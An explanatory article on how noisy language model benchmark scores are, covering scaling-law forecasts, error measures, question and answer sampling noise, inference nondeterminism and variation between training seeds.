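# Benchmark score noise and backtesting of language model capability forecasts

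## What is being forecast, and what counts as an error?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a large body of text to predict which text comes next. People compare these models on tests called benchmarks, and some also try to forecast how models that haven't been trained yet will score. Developers want the forecast before they commit money to an expensive training run. Safety researchers want it because it could help them anticipate the scale at which a dangerous skill will appear. The forecasts miss, sometimes by 1 point and sometimes by 20. But a model's score also changes slightly when it is tested again, or trained again from the same recipe, so we can't tell from the size of a miss alone whether the forecasting method failed.

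### Benchmarks and scores

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define a benchmark as a standardised test that compares AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. Some benchmarks are small. HumanEval, a test of programming, has 164 questions, and SWE-bench Verified, which asks for repairs to real software, has 500. The usual scoring rule, as Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, sets it out, is a plain average. Each question earns a mark of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and over N questions

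score = 100 × (sum of the marks) / N

The score is a percentage, and "point" means one percentage point. One question is worth 0.6 points on HumanEval and 0.2 points on SWE-bench Verified.

A program can grade a maths problem by comparing the final answer with a key, and code by running tests. Where the model has to act in steps, the tester also needs a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools. For multiple choice, the tester has to decide how to get an answer from the model. One question in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, describes a woman outside with a bucket and a dog that is running around to avoid a bath, and offers four continuations. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) computed how much probability the model gave to the text of each ending and took the best-scoring ending as its answer, because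 small models cannot yet handle answering with a letter from A to D. They scored each ending in bits-per-byte, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the text divided by the text's length in bytes, so a lower score is better.

As a model improves, its bits-per-byte changes smoothly, but its mark on a multiple-choice question jumps from 0 to 1. The model may give the right ending of a passage (the dog gets wet, then runs away again) more and more probability, but the mark stays at 0 until that ending is more probable than each of the other three. A model that knows nothing still gets about 25% on four-choice questions by luck.

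### Training runs and scaling laws

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, numbers that developers start at random values and adjust repeatedly as the model processes text. The text is split into tokens, pieces roughly the size of a short word. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated it as six operations per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND for N parameters and D tokens. One of the models that Bhagia and colleagues set out to predict has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 3.95 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

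A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the starting parameters and the order of the text. The same recipe with a different seed yields a somewhat different model. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at some step of its training. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, count every seed and every checkpoint as a separate model. This is sensible when judging a forecast, because a published score belongs to one checkpoint of one run, out of many that the recipe could have produced.

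During training, developers track the loss, which is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to text held back from training. A scaling law is a curve that relates a model's size, data or compute to its loss or benchmark score. Forecasters fit the curve to existing models and use it to predict the loss or score of a new one. The pattern is empirical, so it may not hold beyond the range of the fit.

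### Developers and observers

A developer can forecast one large model's benchmark scores from small models trained with the same recipe. Bhagia and colleagues trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, to predict the scores of two models with 7 billion and 13 billion. The small models had the same architecture and training data mix as the large ones, and together used about 1% as much compute. Since little changes except scale, a forecast error should come from either fitting the wrong curve or noise in the scores.

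Observers have no such control. They predict later models by many developers, whose recipes differ and are often secret, so they have to use public information. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used release dates and, where known, training compute. Release date is a proxy for better methods and larger training runs, both of which come with time. They forecast the performance of frontier models, defined as those that no earlier model outscores. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, instead forecast the score that 98% of models with a given training compute stay below. At 10²⁴ FLOP, they put this boundary at 54% on a set of hard maths problems.

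Some forecasters predict a model's scores from other scores. Observational scaling laws, described in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), base predictions on a few underlying abilities, inferred from a table of models and benchmarks, instead of on model size. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tests a related method on 27 models. The researchers trained their predictor only on models released before the target, revealed one, five or ten of the target's own scores, and predicted the rest. Those few scores helped more than additional older models did. This kind of prediction reduces testing costs, but it only works once someone has the new model, so it can't be used to forecast next year's models.

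### From size to loss, and from loss to score

Both developers and observers often go by way of an intermediate quantity. The developer's version begins with a formula that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted to the losses of their own runs:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which stays above zero because natural text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Both of these terms shrink as N and D grow. If α were 0.5, quadrupling N would halve A/N^α. The forecaster fits the five constants to the small runs, then puts in the N and D of the large one. Bhagia and colleagues applied the formula to bits-per-byte on the right answers of a single benchmark instead of to loss on general text.

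Hoffmann and colleagues wanted the formula mainly for choosing the best balance of model size and training data within a compute budget. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula forecasts poorly beyond the range of the runs it was fitted to, and that its forecasts get worse as the target run's compute grows relative to those runs.

The second step turns loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

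accuracy(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Here k is negative, so accuracy falls as loss rises. A weak model has a high loss and scores near b, the level of chance. A strong model has a low loss, and its score levels off towards a + b, at or near 100%. L₀ is the loss halfway between, where the curve is steepest. The steepness of the curve determines how much an error in the first step, the loss forecast, changes the score forecast. On a four-way test with b = 25 points, a = 75 points and, for illustration, k = −10, a loss forecast that is off by 0.02 shifts the score forecast by almost 4 points around the midpoint. Near either flat end, the same error shifts it very little.

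The second step is needed because people want to know how well a model will perform on tasks, and loss doesn't tell them that directly. Dubey, Jauhri and colleagues (2024) adopted a two-step forecast in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* because existing scaling laws typically predicted only loss. A lower loss does not reliably bring a better score on a given task.

Fitting the score directly to model size or compute works poorly when the small models all score near zero on a hard benchmark, because their scores then show no trend. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) describe a model trained with 10²³ FLOP that scored 25.9% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A standard scaling law fitted to models of at most 10²⁰ FLOP missed that score by 13 points. The researchers then made the test gradually easier by having a stronger model, which was given the worked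 solution, influence each choice of token. With this help the small models scored above zero, and a curve fitted jointly to compute and amount of help predicted the large model's score on the original test, without help, to within 3 points. When Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy from size and data in one step, their average error exceeded 30 points, against about 4 for the two-step forecast.

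Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that predicting accuracy directly from compute worked better than predicting it in two steps. They fitted a power law to the logarithm of accuracy, and their average error was 1.5 points, compared with more than 4 for two-step versions. They argue that errors in the first step compound in the second. Their result conflicts less than it seems to with that of Bhagia and colleagues, because the test conditions differed. Krajewski and colleagues left out small models that scored within 5 points of chance, which removes much of the flat part of the curve, and their targets used at most 6.7 times the compute of the largest fitted run. Bhagia and colleagues extrapolated roughly 80-fold and 200-fold. A direct curve may well be enough for a short extrapolation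 once the small models score above chance.

Observers also forecast in two steps. Pimpale and colleagues fitted a straight line from release date to an index of general ability, then an S-shaped curve from the index to the benchmark score. One of their indices, PC-1, summarises a model's results on many benchmarks in one number. Another, Elo, is calculated from people's votes between pairs of answers. Using an index as an intermediate step improved the forecasts that started from release dates. When the forecasts started from compute, using PC-1 improved them but using Elo made them worse.

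### Measuring a miss

Suppose the forecast score is 42 and the actual score is 40. The absolute error is 2 points. The relative error is the absolute error divided by the actual score, which is 2/40, or 5%. Papers use both measures, sometimes side by side, and sometimes call either one just "error".

The choice between absolute and relative error can reverse a ranking of benchmarks by forecast error. In the direct forecasts by Krajewski and colleagues, the average error was 1.5 points (13.4% in relative terms) on LBPP, a programming benchmark, and 3.0 points (3.7%) on HellaSwag. HellaSwag has the larger absolute error but the smaller relative error because models score far higher on it.

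Some researchers take the relative error of a transformed score, which muddles comparison further. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) uses the negative logarithm of the pass rate, the share of problems that the model solves. The same 2-point miss then looks small or large depending on where it falls:

| Forecast | Result | Absolute error | Relative error of the score | Relative error of its negative logarithm |
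|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 2 points | 20% | 8% |
| 42 | 40 | 2 points | 5% | 5% |
| 92 | 90 | 2 points | 2% | 21% |

Choshen and colleagues also report relative errors, but in loss rather than score. A 4% error in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed error in score, because the S-shaped curve relating the two is steep in some places and flat in others.

Researchers summarize the errors of many forecasts with either the mean absolute error or the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. RMSE gives large misses more weight: misses of 2, 2, 2 and 10 points have a mean absolute error of 4 points and an RMSE of 5.3. Papers often state RMSE on a scale from 0 to 1, so the 0.082 that Pimpale and colleagues report for their best method means 8.2 points. On the same scale, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports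 0.13 (13 points) for extrapolating one model's score on ARC Challenge, a science test, from its loss during training, and 0.02 (2 points) for extrapolating it from a better-chosen intermediate quantity.

A forecaster can also state a range. Coverage is the share of results that fall inside it, so a range with a stated probability of 80% should contain about 80 results in 100. Coverage means little without the width, because a range from 0 to 100 contains every result. Zhang and colleagues use a one-sided version, a boundary that should have 98% of models below it. Their coverage error is the actual share below the boundary minus 98%. When they checked the boundary against models from the following period, the error stayed within 2% on four of six benchmarks. That 2% is a share of models, so the boundary could still be wrong by much more than 2 points of score, or by less.

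### A miss against the noise

The standard deviation of a set of results is roughly their typical distance from their average. The standard error of a benchmark score is the standard deviation of the scores that would result from repeating the whole measurement many times.

In the earlier example, the forecast was 42 and the result was 40. If a rerun typically moves the score by 2 points, this miss is unremarkable, because even a correct curve would miss by at least that much about one time in three, assuming a bell-shaped spread. If a rerun typically moves the score by only 0.2 points, the miss is ten times the noise, and the curve is almost certainly wrong. The noise floor is the error that would remain with a perfect curve, and curve misfit is the error that a wrong curve adds. A published error contains both, and separating them requires a separate measurement of the noise.

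A "rerun" can mean having the same model answer the same questions again, retraining it with another seed, or drawing up a new set of equally good questions. Each changes the score by a different amount. Wang points out that repeated runs on a fixed set of questions never show the noise that comes from the choice of questions. A different prompt or scaffold also shifts the score, but by a fixed offset that repetition doesn't average out.

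Choshen and colleagues found that the best scaling laws in their collection typically mispredicted loss by about 4%. In earlier work, retraining the same architecture from a new random start had changed results by up to 3.5%. They concluded that nobody should expect or require a much better fit. Their figures are for loss alone, across many model families, so they don't establish the lowest error to expect when forecasting any one benchmark score.

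## How much would a score change with other questions or another set of answers?

For a benchmark score, a first estimate of the noise needs only two numbers: the score and the number of questions. Suppose that the questions are a random draw from a large pool of equally good ones, and that the model would get a share p of the whole pool right. Its mark on one randomly drawn question is then 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. The variance of that mark, meaning its average squared distance from p, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent marks add up, so the sum of N marks has variance Np(1 − p). The score is that sum divided by N, which divides the variance by N². The standard error is the square root of what remains:

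standard error = √( p(1 − p) / N )

For a model that gets half of HumanEval's 164 questions right, the standard error is √(0.25/164) = 0.039, or about 4 points. For a model that completes 80% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, it is √(0.16/500) = 0.018, or about 1.8 points. If the spread is bell-shaped, 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, which is 7.7 points either way on HumanEval and 3.5 on SWE-bench Verified. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions.

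### Error bars and clustered questions

The imaginary pool of questions comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Assuming such a pool lets us treat a score as a measure of a skill and not just of performance on 164 particular exercises. Error bars were rare on question-and-answer benchmarks at the time. Miller proposed printing the standard error in parentheses under every score, as other sciences do, and reporting the number of questions. Wang and others who have since measured benchmark noise build on Miller's formulas.

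The simple formula assumes that the questions are independent, and often they aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong at once, so the benchmark holds less information than its size suggests. Miller's correction adds a term for every pair of questions i and j that belong to the same cluster, such as a passage:

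clustered standard error = √( SE² + (1/N²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

Here SE is the uncorrected standard error, sᵢ is the mark on question i and s̄ is the average mark. If marks within a cluster are unrelated, the extra terms roughly cancel, and if the marks always agree, each cluster counts as a single question. The correction tripled the standard error of an Anthropic model's score on DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. It nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in several languages, but added only about a tenth on RACE-H, another reading test.

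Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how much clustering matters by drawing many small tests from larger benchmarks. One of the benchmarks, GSM-Symbolic, contains many variants of each school maths problem, generated from a template. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, a small maths model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws. When they came from only 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals, which don't account for templates, contained the true score only 51% of the time.

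The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software repositories, and Qiu found that differences between repositories explain just 3.4% of the variance in a typical system's results. Even this small share can noticeably increase the standard error when each repository supplies many tasks. If the 12 repositories had about 42 tasks each, the standard error would grow by a factor of √(1 + 41 × 0.034), or about 1.5, from 1.8 points to 2.8. The larger figure applies only if the score is meant to estimate performance on software outside those 12 projects.

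### When the bell curve fails

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, agree that scores need error bars but object to how Miller computes them. The "1.96 standard errors" rule relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent marks has a nearly bell-shaped distribution. This approximation is poor when there are few questions. They simulated thousands of benchmarks for which they knew the model's true accuracy, and found that at 100 questions the nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The intervals were less reliable for smaller benchmarks, and also when computed with the bootstrap, a common alternative that re-draws questions from the existing set.

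The formula fails most clearly at extreme scores. If a model gets every question right, p = 1, so the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval with no width. Bowyer and colleagues found such intervals, and others that extended past 100%, for models tested on the 15 problems of AIME 2025 II, one of the two American Invitational Mathematics Examinations held that year.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend one of two replacements. The Wilson interval contains every possible true accuracy that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that possible accuracy rather than from the observed score. The Bayesian interval treats all accuracies from 0 to 100% as equally likely at first, updates on the marks, and keeps the middle 95% of the resulting distribution (a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + number right and 1 + number wrong). For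 15 right answers out of 15, the Wilson interval runs from 80% to 100%, and the Bayesian interval is almost the same. They extend the Bayesian approach to clustered questions and comparisons between models, which the Wilson interval doesn't cover.

Miller's formula is good enough for mid-range scores on a benchmark with a few hundred questions, but not for AIME or for a model close to a perfect score. At a score of 50% on HumanEval, it gives an interval of 7.7 points either way, compared with 7.6 for the Wilson interval. The simulations drew true accuracies evenly from 0 to 100%, so they included many near the ends, where the bell curve fits worst.

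### Splitting the noise in two

A model normally picks each token by a weighted random draw, so it can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. The standard error above already includes this, but it doesn't show how much of the noise comes from the choice of questions (question-sampling noise) and how much from the luck of the answers (answer-sampling noise). Wang separates them with the law of total variance:

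total variance = variance of the questions' expected marks + average variance of the marks within a question

Suppose a model answers five questions four times each:

| Question | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Share right | Variance within question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
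| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Score | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 50% | average 0.125 |

The last column measures answer-sampling noise. Questions 1 and 5 add none because the model always gets the same result, and question 3 adds the most because the model gets it right half the time. The spread of the five values in the "share right" column around their average of 0.5 measures question-sampling noise. The variance of those values is 0.125, the same as the answer-sampling part, and the two add up to 0.25, which is p(1 − p) for p = 0.5.

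With only four answers per question, though, some of the spread between the shares is due to chance. Wang corrects for this by subtracting 1/(K − 1) of the measured answer variance from the question variance and adding it to the answer variance, where K is the number of answers per question. Here that fraction is a third, and the estimates become 0.083 for questions and 0.167 for answers, so two thirds of the variance comes from the answers.

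If the tester averages K answers to each question, the standard error becomes

√( (question variance + answer variance / K) / N )

Asking each question more times reduces only the part of the error that comes from variation in the model's answers. In the table's example, the standard error is 22 points with one answer per question and would still be 13 points with infinitely many. Only more questions would reduce it further. Miller worked out the same case in theory, for a benchmark whose questions are spread evenly from those the model never gets right to those it always does. Two answers per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and additional answers can never cut it by more than two thirds.

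Many researchers measure noise by running the benchmark a few times and taking the standard deviation of the scores. In the table, the four run scores (60, 60, 40 and 40) have a standard deviation of 12 points, while the estimate from the marks on individual questions is 18. Run scores are a crude guide because they don't show which questions vary. In a simulation by Wang with 100 questions and five answers to each, the estimate from run scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual marks.

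Repeated runs can remove much less noise on real benchmarks. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, had 16 models attempt 99 recent programming problems five times each with two different prompts. Unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one, because models got the same result on all five attempts for about 80% of the problems. Agents can be just as consistent. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra fully completed 42 of 50 computer tasks in all five runs.

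Zhou and colleagues also show that treating the 99 × 5 marks as 495 independent questions gives an interval of the wrong width. It is about half as wide as it should be for predicting the score on new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for predicting a rerun on the same 99. A forecast of the score on the published questions needs the interval for a rerun, while a forecast of the ability behind that score needs the interval for new problems.

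### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's. The second may simply have had easier questions. If both sat the same exam, that explanation disappears and the 10-point gap means more. A paired comparison uses this by subtracting the two models' marks question by question:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

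The covariance is positive when the models tend to find the same questions hard. They usually do, probably because developers train them on similar data with similar methods. The more they agree, the more question-sampling noise cancels. The answer-sampling noise doesn't cancel, because each model's random draws are independent of the other's, but averaging several answers per question reduces it. Wang's figures for two typical models on HumanEval, both at about 50%, show the effect of each step:

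| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Separate scores, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

"Significant" here means a gap this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the models were equally good. Together, pairing and averaging make the test roughly three to five times as sensitive without adding questions.

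Averaging answers helps a lot because, in paired comparisons, sampling answers usually adds more noise than sampling questions. Wang found this across many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems with about 1,000 answers per problem and model, the question part of the standard error was typically less than half the answer part. For two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, tested on SWE-bench Verified, the question part was about a sixth of the answer part. Averaging 36 answers per task would then cut the total noise to about a quarter of its level with one answer per task.

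Zhou and colleagues found the opposite, with question sampling adding much more noise than randomness in the answers, but they were splitting the variance of single scores. That variance includes the difference between easy and hard problems, most of which pairing removes. They also used settings that made the answers less random than usual. Even with pairing, a small benchmark can still fail to separate similar models. When Zhou and colleagues compared neighbours in their 16-model ranking problem by problem, they couldn't tell which model was better in 12 of the 15 pairs.

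Miller used the paired formula to calculate how many questions a benchmark needs. Under plausible assumptions, it needs about 970 to detect a true difference of 3 points between two models 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, even if there is no answer-sampling noise. HumanEval has about a sixth as many.

### Why temperature zero doesn't help

Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. The same question often gets different answers even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token and so should give the same answer every time.

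Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem to rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no single user can see or control. When Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero, it got 80 different texts. After it rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order, all 1,000 texts were identical.

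A rounding error can change a model's answer when two tokens are almost equally likely. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in which "have" had a probability of 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. In another run of the same question, "know" was more likely, and the rest of the output followed from that word. Reasoning models encounter many such near-ties because they write long working before they answer. Yuan and colleagues ran one with 7 billion parameters on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 at temperature zero, under 12 combinations of batch size, chip type and number of chips. Its score had a standard deviation of 9 points with the usual 16-bit numbers and zero with 32-bit numbers, which round far less.

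Fixing the random seed at a higher temperature has the same weakness, since rounding can still change which token is drawn. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) also reports that most commercial services either offer no control over the seed or don't keep results stable when their infrastructure changes.

Perfect repeatability would still leave luck in the score, because it would fix one set of answers out of the many that the model could have given. Wang calls fixed seeds and low temperatures brittle because they only work on exactly the same model. Even slight further training would amount to drawing a new set of answers.

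Lowering the temperature can also turn answer noise, which averaging over repeated answers would remove, into question noise, which it would not. Miller gives the example of true/false questions on which a model's chance of being right ranges evenly from 0 to 100%. At normal temperature the question variance is 1/12 and the answer variance is 1/6. At temperature zero the model always gets a question right if its chance was above 50% and always gets it wrong if its chance was below 50%. The answer variance falls to zero, but the question variance triples to 1/4, so the total is unchanged. Wang observed much the same on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Answer noise was larger than question noise at temperature 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, with similar totals.

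### Reasoning benchmarks with few questions

AIME has become a standard test for reasoning models, although a full year's exam has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small models 20 times each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The largest were on AIME 2024 and on AMC 2023, which has 40 problems. If answers are independent, the standard deviation on 30 problems can't exceed 9.1 points, the value if every problem were a coin toss, so 15 more likely describes the gap between the best run and the worst. Their advice to average at least 10 runs is still sound.

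*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) allows a cleaner estimate. Its model averaged 27.7% on AIME 2024. The researchers computed 16 separate scores, each from eight answers per problem, and the scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 points. With one answer per problem, answer-sampling noise would therefore be about 2.0 × √8, or 5.7 points. The total standard error would be √(0.277 × 0.723/30), or 8.2 points. Since variances add, question-sampling noise accounts for the remaining √(8.2² − 5.7²), or about 5.9 points. The two kinds of noise are nearly equal for this model, and sampling more answers per problem can remove only the answer-sampling noise.

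Testers repeat small benchmarks more often than large ones. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) notes that the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a public ranking of models, ran AIME 2025 ten times but MMLU-Pro, which has over 12,000 questions, only once. For a model like the one above, ten runs would reduce the answer-sampling noise from 5.7 to 1.8 points, but the noise from the choice of problems would stay at 5.9 points. Two five-run averages for the same model would typically still differ by a few points, which is consistent with the warning in the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) that even averages over five runs can disagree.

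The same report includes a rare direct test of how scores change with the questions. Models took AIME exams from 1983 to 2025, and their scores differed widely from year to year. Some of that variation may come from real changes in difficulty or from old problems that appeared in the training data, so it probably overstates the noise from question sampling alone. Still, a model's AIME 2025 score reflects only one year's questions.

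## How much does a score change when the same model is trained again?

A finished model's score can change when it answers the same questions again or is given new ones. A forecast is about a model that nobody has trained yet, so it also has to allow for training noise, the change in score when a developer trains the same recipe again with a different seed.

### How small differences grow

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) found that changing a single bit in one starting parameter made runs differ about as much as a new seed did. Each training step computes its update from the current parameters, so a small difference alters the next update, which alters the one after that.

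Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, isolated this process by copying a partly trained network, changing one copy slightly, and training both on identical data in the same order. Early in training, changing one parameter was enough to send the copies towards different solutions, but the same change later had little effect. The gap between the copies' parameters did not grow exponentially, unlike small differences in a chaotic system such as the weather.

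Changing only the starting parameters or only the data order seems to produce most of the noise that changing both does. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of small language models had a standard deviation of 0.0076 across five runs with new starting parameters, 0.0072 with a new data order and 0.0082 with both. If the two effects were independent and additive, the last figure would be about 0.0105, though five runs give only rough estimates.

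### Ten copies of a 7-billion-parameter model

The reference measurement for benchmark scores comes from *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, by Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024). They trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each, using the same architecture and the same data in the same order, and varied only the starting parameters. They tested 21 checkpoints from each run on 13 benchmarks and calculated the standard deviation across the ten runs at each checkpoint. The seed figures below are those standard deviations, averaged over the 21 checkpoints. The half-width is the 95% margin for question sampling, and the last column divides it by 1.96 to give the standard error.

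| Benchmark | Questions | Seed standard deviation | 95% sampling half-width | Sampling standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 0.80 | 2.74 | 1.40 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 1.11 | 3.98 | 2.03 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 0.87 | 1.07 | 0.55 |

The seed standard deviation is smaller than the standard error on most benchmarks but larger on five. It is more than 1.5 times as large on BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks), MMLU (a broad test of knowledge) and MATH, and slightly larger on two trivia benchmarks. It is below the half-width on every benchmark, but a half-width is nearly two standard errors, so that comparison makes training noise look smaller.

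Even then, the two columns measure different things. The seed column shows how much the score varies when the model is retrained and tested on the same questions, while the sampling column shows the variation from testing one trained model on new questions.

For a forecast, variation at the end of training matters more than the average over the whole run. At the final checkpoint, the seed standard deviation was 0.12 points on HellaSwag, 0.87 on ARC-Challenge and 1.75 on HumanEval. The HumanEval figure is higher than its average in the table, probably because early checkpoints solved almost nothing, so their scores had little room to differ. These estimates are also imprecise because they come from only ten runs. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, or 1.2 to 3.2 points for HumanEval.

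These models were weak by current standards, scoring 1.5% on MATH, 4.1% on GSM8K and 25.9% on MMLU. The MMLU score is about what guessing gives, so the MMLU noise is noise in guessing. It fell from 0.57 to 0.22 points when the researchers had the models choose between answer texts instead of letters.

Other pretraining studies report similar figures. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores across several benchmarks of 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% for three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model. Scores varied about as much between checkpoints of one run. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in accuracy across eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even with the data order fixed, but relatively stable scores on HellaSwag.

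### Lucky runs and better runs

If one run scores a point higher than another, it may be a better model, or it may have happened to get a few more of these particular questions right. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, separated the two possibilities by training an image classifier 60,000 times. Suppose that a fresh run gets question i wrong with probability εᵢ, and that its errors on different questions are independent. Then

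standard deviation of the score = √( Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) ) / N

This formula predicted 0.145 points for the fully trained classifiers, and the actual figure was 0.149. Jordan also split the test images into two halves. The top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. Nearly all of the difference between runs came from some happening to do better on those particular images. Jordan estimated that the runs' accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of 0.033 points.

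Luck of this kind shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. Madaan and colleagues' runs fit that pattern on HellaSwag. The standard deviation across seeds was 2.06 points on a selected subset of 100 questions, ten times the figure for the full benchmark, which has about a hundred times as many questions. On ARC-Challenge, it rose from 0.80 points on the full benchmark to 1.80 on the subset, less than the 2.7 that the square-root formula implies. Some of the difference between runs may therefore be real, although the subset wasn't a random sample.

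The formula also implies that independent errors cannot produce more training noise than the ordinary standard error, and they produce that much only if every question is equally likely to be answered wrong. On BIG-Bench Hard, MMLU and MATH, training noise was well above this limit, so the errors must have been correlated, with some runs doing better or worse on many questions at once.

Jordan found that runs truly differ in quality when training is unstable or when the test data looks unlike the training data. Classifiers trained on photographs, for example, had a true standard deviation of 0.257 points on sketches of objects, compared with 0.034 on photographs. The second situation may be common for language models, because exam questions look unlike most of their training text.

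### Fifty small models

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended Pythia, an open series of language models, to ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each new seed changed both the starting parameters and the data order. Scores were generally consistent within each size, but two runs with the same overall accuracy could still give different answers. By the end of training, their agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

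It's harder to say how the spread changes with model size. Van der Wal and colleagues rescaled the scores on each task to have a standard deviation of 1 within each size before calculating the variances they published, so a size with a spread of 0.2 points and one with a spread of 2 points would look alike.

The rescaled figures show that, at every model size, runs that were good at one task tended to be good at others. Van der Wal and colleagues averaged each run's scores on four tasks. The variance of that average would be about 0.25 if the task scores varied independently and 1 if they rose and fell together. The actual values were between 0.58 and 0.98. In Jordan's fully trained image classifiers, by contrast, a lucky run had almost no advantage on new images.

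The value of 0.98 is for the largest size, where two of the ten runs went wrong. Van der Wal and colleagues flagged runs more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size, and these were the only two out of fifty. Both had spikes in their training loss. Their parameter statistics began to diverge from those of the other runs long before their scores dropped, but the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final scores reliably from those statistics.

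### Is training noise bell-shaped?

The sum of many independent errors roughly follows a normal distribution, so a normal distribution fits the scores of the fully trained image classifiers well, but it does not fit a set of eight ordinary runs and two failures.

Even when nothing goes wrong in training, scores from repeated runs can split into two groups. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, reset its last layers at random and trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, some runs scored near 0% because the models never learned to reply in the required format, while the rest scored 25% or more. The two groups were still visible when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so the split did not come only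 from marking answers right or wrong. With 1.5 billion parameters, every run scored around chance (25%) or better.

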